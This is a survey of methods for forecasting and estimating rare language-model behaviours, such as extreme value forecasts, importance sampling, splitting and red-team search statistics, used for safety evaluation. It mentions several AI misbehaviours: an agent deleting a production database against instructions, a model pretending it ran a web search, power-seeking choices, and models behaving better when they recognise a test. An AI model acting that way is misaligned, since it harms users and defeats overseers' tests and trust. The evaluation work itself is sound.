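*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, presents a method for forecasting a behaviour from tests in which it never occurred. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, the tester can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

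Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). They aim to extrapolate from such estimates to larger values of n. For example, Q(100,000) is roughly the highest elicitation probability in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

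To do this, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of values approximately follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution. If the scores behave this way, then among the highest scores

ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ as + b,

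which is a straight line with a negative slope a. The Gumbel-tail method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast score, s = −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

Suppose the tenth highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 10^−6, the highest is 10^−4, and the fitted line passes through both. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the exponent's magnitude from 6 to 4, or by a third. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold step reduces the magnitude by a third of its current value. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

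The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold. Jones and colleagues combine it with the ordinary test results to forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce the behaviour.

For their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would reply to each query with a fixed sentence of harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude,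 so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any event, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. The method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's barely changed.

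Even so, an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method usually gives the right scale, but a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

A fixed sentence also misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would not be exceeded. This experiment used 10,000 queries per setting and excluded substances for which the model already complied readily. Another experiment varied the system prompt and forecast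 how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose actions such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate this assumption. They also note that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, so the experiments do not show that the line remains straight at billions of queries.

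### What later tests found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. The behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment only eight times the size of the test.

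They show mathematically that random noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high, but two other problems can make it far too low. The line of top scores may bend upwards beyond the range of the test, or the test may miss a rare kind of query that is much riskier than the rest. In one of their constructed experiments, highly optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains some. The forecast can therefore be too low even when both sets come from the same distribution.

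Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60, and also lowered the highest risk. But a model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In one trial without their safeguard against raising risk, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

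*Estimating Tail Risks* reports accurate forecasts on harmful requests, using estimates that cover any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence. However, it randomly split paraphrases of the same 309 requests between test and deployment, and the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better estimates of individual elicitation probabilities could also improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

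OpenAI has compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with the rates seen after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies as the forecast. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

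Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, and concerned how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, mainly because their simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. When a rate had changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

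They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at or above about 0.003%, the lowest rate they expected to detect, and found none after release. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur about 30 times in a million conversations. They also give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has a 9.5% chance of including it, but a billion real conversations would produce about 100 such catastrophes.

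## How can rates too small to count be estimated?

To estimate a rate with a relative error of about 10%, a tester needs about 100 events, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. If the event happens once in 100,000 trials, that takes about 10 million trials. Two techniques from physics and engineering can reduce this number. Importance sampling draws runs from an altered system that produces the event often, then corrects for the alteration. Splitting uses the unaltered system but makes extra copies of runs that are partway to the event. Both techniques estimate the event's rate, unlike adversarial search, which only looks for an example.

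### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that the system under test produces a particular run x. Let Q(x) be the probability that an altered version of the system, called the proposal, produces the same run. The event rate p is the sum of P(x) over every run that contains the event. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)].

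The right-hand side is an average over runs of the proposal, in which a run counts as its weight, P(x)/Q(x), if it contains the event and as zero otherwise. To estimate this average, the tester draws n runs from the proposal, adds up the weights of those that contain the event, and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every event-containing run that the system can.

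For a language model, the weight is the product of one ratio per token. The probabilities have to match the real sampling settings. For example, if the deployed system uses top-p sampling, a run containing a token that top-p excludes has a weight of zero.

Suppose the file agent writes a deletion command with a wildcard in 1 run in 1,000, and the pattern matches the ledger in 1 in 100 of those runs. The event rate is then 1 in 100,000. A tester builds a proposal that writes such a command in 20% of runs and chooses a matching pattern in half of those runs, but otherwise behaves like the agent. The proposal deletes the ledger in 10% of runs, and each of these runs has a weight of (0.001/0.2) × (0.01/0.5), or 0.0001. In 900 runs the tester expects about 90 deletions, which would give an estimate of 90 × 0.0001 / 900, or 1 in 100,000.

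Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in such an estimate. Let r be the probability of the event under the proposal. Let D be the variance of the weights among runs with the event, divided by the square of their mean. The squared relative error is

[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / n.

The first term is large when the proposal seldom produces the event, and the second is large when the weights are uneven. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is zero, so the squared relative error is 9/n, and a relative error of 10% requires 900 runs. Direct sampling uses the system as its own proposal, with r equal to 0.00001, which gives the 10 million trials above. If the weights varied by as much as their mean, D would be 1 and the tester would need 1,900 runs.

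A perfect proposal would produce only runs in which the event occurs, in the same relative proportions as the system produces them. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. However, the tester would already have to know p to build this proposal.

### When the proposal misses a route to the event

Suppose the agent can also destroy the ledger by saving a report over it, and does so in another 1 run in 100,000, so the true rate is 2 in 100,000. Under the proposal, which encourages deletions, the agent overwrites the ledger in only one run in a million. In 900 runs there is a 99.9% chance that it never does. The tester then sees about 90 deletions, all with the same weight, and reports a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%. Nothing in the data shows that this is half the true rate.

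The method is still unbiased. A run that overwrites the ledger has a weight of 10, so if one turns up, the estimate jumps to about 1.1%, more than 500 times the true rate. Over thousands of repetitions, these rare overestimates would balance the usual underestimates, but the tester does the test only once. In this example, D is about 25,000. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 25 million runs, five times as many as direct sampling.

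An importance-sampling estimate is therefore not an upper bound, however small its error bar. After 900 clean runs of the unaltered agent, the zero-failure bound is 0.33%, which is far weaker than an estimate of 1 in 100,000 but covers every route to the event, including routes nobody has thought of. A tester could split the budget between importance sampling and 450 runs of the unaltered agent, which would give a bound of 0.66% if all 450 were clean. Importance sampling does not reduce the number of ordinary runs needed to guard against missed routes.

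### Checking the weights

Testers usually check the weights with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 90 events with equal weights, the effective sample size is 90. If one event has a weight 100 times as large as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 3.5, because that event dominates the estimate.

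A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one gives little reassurance. In the example above, it is at its maximum of 90 in exactly the cases where the estimate is wrong by half. Yang and colleagues note the same problem in their own method, where routes that never appear in the sample can make the true spread of the weights arbitrarily large while the observed spread stays small.

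Chatterjee and Diaconis show in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018) that, in fairly general conditions, about e^K samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and proposal distributions, which is the average of ln(target probability / proposal probability) over draws from the target. For a rare event, the relevant target is the system's distribution over runs that contain the event. If the file agent can only delete the ledger, each run with a deletion is ten times as probable under this target as under the proposal, so e^K is 10, which is about how many runs it takes to see one deletion.

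The rule works well when the logarithm of the ratio is similar for most runs. It fails when the agent can also overwrite the ledger, because the ratio is 5 for deletions and 500,000 for overwrites. The formula then gives about 1,600 samples, but the tester would need about a million to see the ledger overwritten once. Calculating K also requires knowing what the event's runs look like, so a tester who has missed a route will get K wrong.

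### Early work on single tokens

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) examines how often a given token would be a small model's top choice for the next token on randomly drawn inputs. This is a narrower question than most safety tests address. The model always took its top choice, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare token. The first uses importance sampling to favour inputs likely to produce the token. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no such input and the estimate is zero. The second takes the list of numbers that the model computes internally from each input, splits each list into two components, and recombines components from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million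 combinations. This method assumes that the components are independent, which they may not be, and its estimates tend to be too high for rare tokens.

### Steered proposals

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* fixes the input and studies how the output varies by chance, as a tester of the file agent would. Its proposals are made by steering the model, which means adjusting its internal activity while it writes. The steered model refuses harmful requests less often but otherwise writes much as before. Strong steering produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the original model's, so the weights become uneven.

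The method has two ways to keep the proposal close to the original model. It can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's at every step, or it can steer only the first part of the answer and let the original model finish. In the second case, every token after the steered part has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. Blending guarantees that the proposal can produce anything the original can, but the weights can still be large. With an equal blend, each token's ratio can be as high as 2, so a 50-token answer could in principle have a weight of 2^50, or about 10^15.

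The method chooses its settings by minimising an estimate of the divergence K in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. It bases this estimate on harmful answers that trial proposals have already produced, so a kind of harmful answer that no trial proposal produces does not affect the choice.

The paper tested five models on the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no event 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, on 20 questions each. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

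These comparisons cannot validate estimates much below 1 in 10,000. Even at an observed rate of 0.1%, a count from 10,000 direct samples has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparisons also left out requests that produced no harmful answer in the direct samples, where a missed route would be hardest to notice. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the paper estimates that Phi-4 would answer harmfully 5 times in a trillion, a rate too low for any feasible count to confirm. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, although a paraphrase had an estimated rate of 14%.

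The paper checked directly whether its estimates identify dangerous wording. For 100 of the requests, it took the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 ordinary answers.

| Model | Original requests with a harmful answer in 100 samples | Same requests, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This result does not depend on the weights, so it is good evidence that the estimates can rank requests even where their exact values are uncertain. It also means that a developer can infer little from a tiny estimate for one wording about what will happen when the next user phrases the same request differently. Estimates for many requests are more useful, because developers can use them in the extreme value forecasts described earlier.

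### Training a proposal

A steered proposal needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the behaviour. The training signal is a quantity that rises as the behaviour becomes more likely, such as the probability of a particular word at each step. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's.

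The experiments show that a proposal can easily miss routes to the event. The copy concentrated on a few easy routes when the penalty was too small, which led to a severe underestimate of the event's rate. The event stayed rare when the penalty was too large. The method adjusts the penalty during training, using the effective sample size as a rough guide.

For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding only the deletion command. Some of the resulting runs would lack the extra permissions, but the judge would score those as zero, so they would only waste samples. A training signal that left out one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal might then almost never use that method.

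To measure the method's accuracy, Yang and colleagues needed events with known rates. They mostly used the appearance of a chosen word within 10 to 50 tokens. A tester can estimate the rate of such an event from ordinary runs. At each step until the word appears, the tester records the probability that the model will write it next, then adds up these probabilities. Averaged over many runs, the sum equals the event rate. From about a million runs, Yang and colleagues estimated a rate of 4 in a billion with a standard error of 0.74%. Counting how often the word appeared in those runs would probably have found no cases. Summing the probabilities requires no proposal when the tester can define the event by one token.

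On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, the method used 128 samples per estimate after training. For words with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less computing than direct sampling at the same accuracy, even counting the computing used for training.

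The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. The largest saving was a factor of 35 when three words had to appear in a given order, and 11 when they could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways the event could occur. For three-word events with rates of 1 in 10,000 or more, direct sampling was more efficient. An agent can carry out most dangerous actions in many more ways than three words can be arranged.

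### Splitting, step by step

Splitting divides a rare event into stages. An event with a rate of 1 in 100,000 might require five stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. If the tester can restart runs from each stage, a few hundred runs are enough to estimate each chance, and the product of the five is the event rate. The milestone analysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also multiplied success rates, but its runs started from states the testers had prepared, whereas splitting starts them from states the system reached by itself.

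Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a version from 1996 that physicists devised to simulate how proteins bind. It begins with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N. Here a weight is the share of the system's total probability that an output represents. The method then repeats the following steps until the outputs are complete:

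1. The original model extends every partial output by some number of tokens.
2. The method sorts the partial outputs into groups, called bins, according to how likely they seem to lead to the event.
3. Each bin that contains any outputs gets about the same number of places. The method fills a bin's places by drawing from the outputs already in it, with chances proportional to their weights, and may draw the same output several times.
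4. The new copies in a bin share its total weight equally.

The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that contain the event.

Suppose the tester starts 100 runs of the file agent, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first checkpoint, 99 runs look ordinary and one has begun a deletion command. The tester continues 50 runs from each bin and divides the bin's total weight equally among them. The 50 ordinary runs now weigh 0.99/50, or 0.0198 each, and the 50 copies of the run that began a deletion weigh 0.01/50, or 0.0002 each. If two of those copies go on to delete the ledger, the estimated rate is 0.0004. With direct sampling, the tester would have had only one run at that stage and would probably have seen no deletion.

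The method is unbiased because copying does not change any run's expected weight. Suppose a run of weight w is in a bin with total weight W and m places. Each place goes to that run with probability w/W, and each copy weighs W/m. The expected total weight of its copies is m × (w/W) × (W/m), which is w. The original model generates every token, so the weights need no correction for sampling from a different distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased for any choice of bins, even random ones.

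The choice of bins affects how much the estimates vary. Copies of one run share its history, so 50 copies of one unusual run provide much less information than 50 independent runs. If no run begins a deletion command, there is no promising run to copy.

Liu and colleagues found that the judge's score for an unfinished text is a poor guide early on, before anything harmful has appeared. The best versions of their method first group texts by the model's internal activity and later switch to the judge's score.

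### How much splitting saves

In Liu and colleagues' main test, a small model trained on children's stories continued one about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. About a million direct samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 for continuations that an automatic classifier scored as highly toxic. The table compares methods using 14,336 samples per estimate over 40 repetitions. The row for direct sampling is calculated from the reference rate. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), uses learned functions to guide partial texts towards the desired ending.

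| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation, per 100,000 | Estimates of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Steered proposals | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, best bins | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |

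Liu and colleagues tried several kinds of bins for Weighted Ensemble. The best kind gave a modest gain, matching the accuracy of direct sampling that used 2.16 times as many samples. A version that combined internal activity with the judge's score gained almost nothing, and one that used only the judge's score did worse than direct sampling. Even the best version had a standard deviation larger than the rate it was estimating.

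The spreads in the table imply that both proposal methods were also noisier than direct sampling on this task, although they returned zero far less often. The noise presumably comes from a few large overestimates. A method can therefore be a bad estimator even if it nearly always produces a positive number. The reference rate is based on only 13 events and has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, so the averages in the table do not show which method is closest to the truth.

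Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. In three categories with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average estimates from their best method were 14% to 26% away from the reference, compared with 31% to 129% for steered proposals. At a rate of 3.8%, there was little to gain over direct sampling, which has a relative error of about 16% with the same number of samples.

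A further experiment shows how missing a route to an event can make the estimate too low. Liu and colleagues ran each method for a narrow definition of toxicity, then reused the samples for a wider definition, under which the rate was 2.9 in 10,000. The two proposal methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000 because they had concentrated on the original event, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble gave between 2.8 and 3.3. Being able to reuse old samples is useful because developers often revise what counts as harmful.

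### Rewriting one text many times

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses transition path sampling. The method starts with one complete text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that favours high scores on some measure. After many rounds, the accepted texts follow the model's distribution, skewed in a known way. The method repeats this with weaker and stronger biases toward high scores, then combines and reweights all the texts to recover the original probabilities.

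The paper applied path sampling to another small story model and measured how often its 100-token continuations were hard to read. With about 400 million tokens each, path sampling could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Doubling the number of rounds changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their own size, so according to the paper they are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts to read were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which suggests that a filter could catch them by looking for repetition.

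Yang and colleagues later tried path sampling on five words with known rates. It estimated 6.0 in 10,000 for a word with a rate of 6.2, and 0.7 in 100,000 for a word with a rate of 1.1. For the other three words, which were rarer, it never found the event and returned zero. Yang and colleagues' own method came within a factor of two on all five with less computation. Adjusting path sampling to each word might have helped, but they did not do this. They also warn that path sampling can pass the usual test of whether the rounds have settled down without ever reaching the event.

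### Splitting without text

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addresses Wu and Hilton's question about single tokens, but applies splitting to the model's internal activity instead of to text. It starts with a population of activity patterns from random inputs and scores each by how close the chosen token comes to being the model's top choice. It discards the lowest-scoring patterns, replaces them with copies of the others, and makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ. It repeats these steps with higher thresholds until the token is the top choice. The estimated rate is the product of the shares that survive each round.

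Working with activity avoids the search for a rare input, but the random moves require a statistical model of the activity patterns that real inputs produce. If that statistical model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and more samples will not correct it. The tests covered models with one, two and four layers and token rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, splitting beat the best earlier method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When the scoring gave underestimates a much larger penalty, the earlier method could win because it tended to overestimate, which is usually less dangerous in a safety claim.

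*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts, using only the model's replies. The method converts lists of random numbers into prompts, finds which prompts bring the model closest to the event, and explores around those. The paper estimates the rates of two events, extremely long replies and extremely repetitive ones, with as few as 200 queries. It tests ten open models on both events, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long replies.

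Real users do not write prompts by converting random numbers, and the rates changed with the conversion method. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in deployment. The models also used greedy decoding, so the figures account for randomness in the prompt but not in the reply.

### What the methods need

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
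|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals | Parameters | Examples of the behaviour |
| Trained proposals | Parameters | A training signal related to the event |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to pause and copy outputs; internal activity for the best results | A way to group partial outputs |
| Path sampling | Ability to continue a partial output | A graded score that rises towards the event |
| Splitting in internal activity | Internal activity | A model of typical activity |
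| Splitting over prompts | Replies only | A graded score and an artificial distribution of prompts |

Developers have full access to their own models, but outside testers often see only the replies. Whatever the access, every method needs a way to reach the event. A proposal must be able to produce it, and splitting needs partial runs that look more promising than others. If the event has no warning signs, such as one unlucky token in an otherwise normal command, splitting cannot identify promising runs until the event has happened.

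These methods need a more accurate judge than counting does. In the example with 900 runs of the proposal, a harmless run with no wildcard command has a weight of 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25, while a real deletion has a weight of 0.0001. If the judge wrongly flags one of these harmless runs, the estimate rises by 1.25/900, or about 0.14 percentage points, which is more than 100 times the true rate. A person should therefore check flagged runs with large weights. Missed events distort the estimate less if the judge misses all kinds equally. For example, a judge that catches 60% of events of every kind gives an estimate that is 40% too low. If the judge never recognises one kind of event, the effect on the estimate is the same as if the proposal had missed a route.

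### Reasoning models and long agent runs

The tests of steered proposals covered only single questions to models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating Tail Risks* gives formulas for reasoning models and for conversations but does not test them. For a reasoning model, the weight must include every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, the tester also needs a simulated user. The user's probabilities cancel out of the weight because the same user talks to both the proposal and the original. The replies that an agent receives from its tools would cancel for the same reason.

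Length is a more serious obstacle, because the divergence K adds up over the tokens of a run and the number of samples needed grows as e^K. If the mismatch averages 0.01 per token, e^K is about 1.6 for a 50-token reply, 22,000 for 1,000 tokens, and 10^43 for 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily write in one task. The proposal for the file agent avoided this by changing only two decisions. Doing the same for a real agent requires knowing in advance which decisions matter.

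Splitting avoids this problem with weights, but the tester has to copy the agent's whole situation at each checkpoint. For the file agent, that means copying the folder as well as the text, which is easy in a simulated computer. Copying is much harder if the agent has sent an email or changed a live website. None of the studies above estimated the rate of an action in a long agent run. Yang and colleagues' outputs had at most 50 tokens, and the longest continuations in the path-sampling study had 100.

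## What does a failed search for the behaviour show?

Adversarial search treats finding an input that produces the event as an optimisation problem. A tester of the file agent might vary the folder's contents, see which versions bring the agent closest to removing the ledger, and build new versions from those. The searcher can be a person (a red-teamer) or a program, and many of these programs use a language model to write the inputs.

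In ordinary sampling, each input comes from a fixed distribution, so the share of runs with the event estimates its rate. A searcher instead picks inputs that look dangerous and uses earlier results to choose the next ones. If 40 of 200 such runs remove the ledger, ordinary users do not necessarily face a 20% risk. If none of them does, the rule of three does not apply, because the runs were not independent draws from ordinary use.

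A success is easier to interpret because, once the tester has reproduced it and checked the judge's verdict, it proves that the event is possible under those conditions. Sometimes the proof comes from real use. In July 2025, as *toward a public science of model behavior* recounts, Replit's coding agent deleted a startup's production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions. But the search has to use the conditions stated in the claim. A prompt that asks the file agent to delete the ledger will probably work, but it is no evidence about what the agent does when the user wants to keep the file.

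### The probability that a search finds the event

Let d be the probability that one complete search finds the event in a system that can produce it. One search then misses the event with probability 1 − d, and c independent searches all miss it with probability

(1 − d)^c.

If d is 50%, five searches all miss the event only 3% of the time. If d is 5%, they all miss it 77% of the time. A report that five red teams found nothing therefore means little without an estimate of d.

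Testers can estimate d with positive controls, which are systems known to perform the action. Suppose a tester trains ten versions of the file agent to remove the ledger in certain situations, and the search finds the behaviour in all ten. The lowest d compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies d^10 = 0.05, so d is about 74%. A search may therefore miss the behaviour up to 26% of the time. This is the same calculation as for the zero-failure bound, with a missed control as the event.

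| Controls found | 95% lower bound on d | Chance that one search misses, at most | Chance that three independent searches all miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 45% | 9% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 39% | 6% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |

Suppose a search has a 74% chance of finding the behaviour in an agent that has it (d = 74%) and never reports it in an agent that doesn't. One failed search would then lower the probability that the agent has the behaviour from 50% to 21%.

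Controls can also link a failed search to a rate of the behaviour. Suppose each of 59 control agents removes the ledger in one ordinary run in 10,000, and the search finds the behaviour in all 59. The search would then miss the behaviour in a real agent with that rate at most about 5% of the time. Meeting the same standard by sampling takes 29,956 ordinary runs with no removal.

All of this depends on how closely the controls resemble the real case. If every control removes the ledger with a wildcard command, the tester learns only how well the search finds wildcard deletions. The search might never find an agent that overwrites the ledger. More searches by the same team with the same tools would then miss it too, so the last column of the table would be wrong.

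### One campaign is one trial

A red-teamer may send a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the previous reply. Kaur argues that this is one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would overstate the evidence by up to a hundredfold.

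Kaur's other point concerns searches that succeed against acceptable systems as well as dangerous ones. Let q1 be the probability that a campaign produces harm from a system with elevated risk, and q0 the probability that it does so from a system with acceptable risk. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

If q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so one failed campaign lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 10%. If both are 90%, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign provides no evidence. Kaur measures this discrimination in bits, each of which halves the odds of elevated risk. The rates in the table are illustrative.

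| Test with no harm found | Trials | q1 | q0 | Evidence in bits | Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| Discriminating search | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 9 |
| Discriminating search | 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 | 59,000 |
| Undiscriminating search | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 7.6 |

A benchmark at the rates in the first row would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one discriminating campaign. The undiscriminating search succeeds just as often against dangerous systems, but five of its failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the discriminating search. If developers publish only an attack success rate and leave out q0, readers cannot tell which kind of search they ran.

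A powerful enough search may succeed against almost any model. *Fundamental limitations of alignment* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it. An ordinary softmax gives every text a positive probability, so a search with unlimited effort and unrestricted inputs might not separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. A limited search can separate them if the behaviour takes less effort to trigger in dangerous models.

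Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires systems whose risk is known to be acceptable, but an upper bound is enough for a cautious calculation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that their automated tests reliably separate intentionally misaligned models from baseline ones. Even then, a real target that recognises the test and behaves better during it would be harder to catch than the controls, so the estimate of q1 would be too high.

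### Simulated agents with known failure rates

In robotics and simulated driving, researchers can sometimes run enough ordinary trials to measure a rare failure rate directly, and then see how quickly a search finds a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. An agent failed if the car hit a wall or the humanoid fell over. The starting conditions were the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial posture.

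The finished agents failed too rarely for a program to learn from their failures, so Uesato and colleagues trained one on records of earlier, weaker versions of each agent to predict failure. To search, they drew many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They compared this search with random testing and with replaying conditions that had caused failures during training.

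| Average runs needed to find one failure | Random testing | Learned search | Replay of past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, median of five agents | 1,000 | 5 | No usable past failures |
| Humanoid, median of five agents | 110,000 | 33 | 10,000 |
| Humanoid, slowest of five agents | 180,000 | 56 | 220,000 |

For the median humanoid agent, random testing would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, which is more runs than the agent's entire training used. If the learned search finds a failure once in 33 runs on average, 100 runs give the same chance. This detection probability is a measured one because the failures were known to exist.

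Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the learned search would not be enough if the finished agent's failures looked nothing like earlier failures. The replay method had this problem with one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle every starting posture that had made it fall during training but still fell from others. Replay would never have found those falls, so the search had to go back to random testing.

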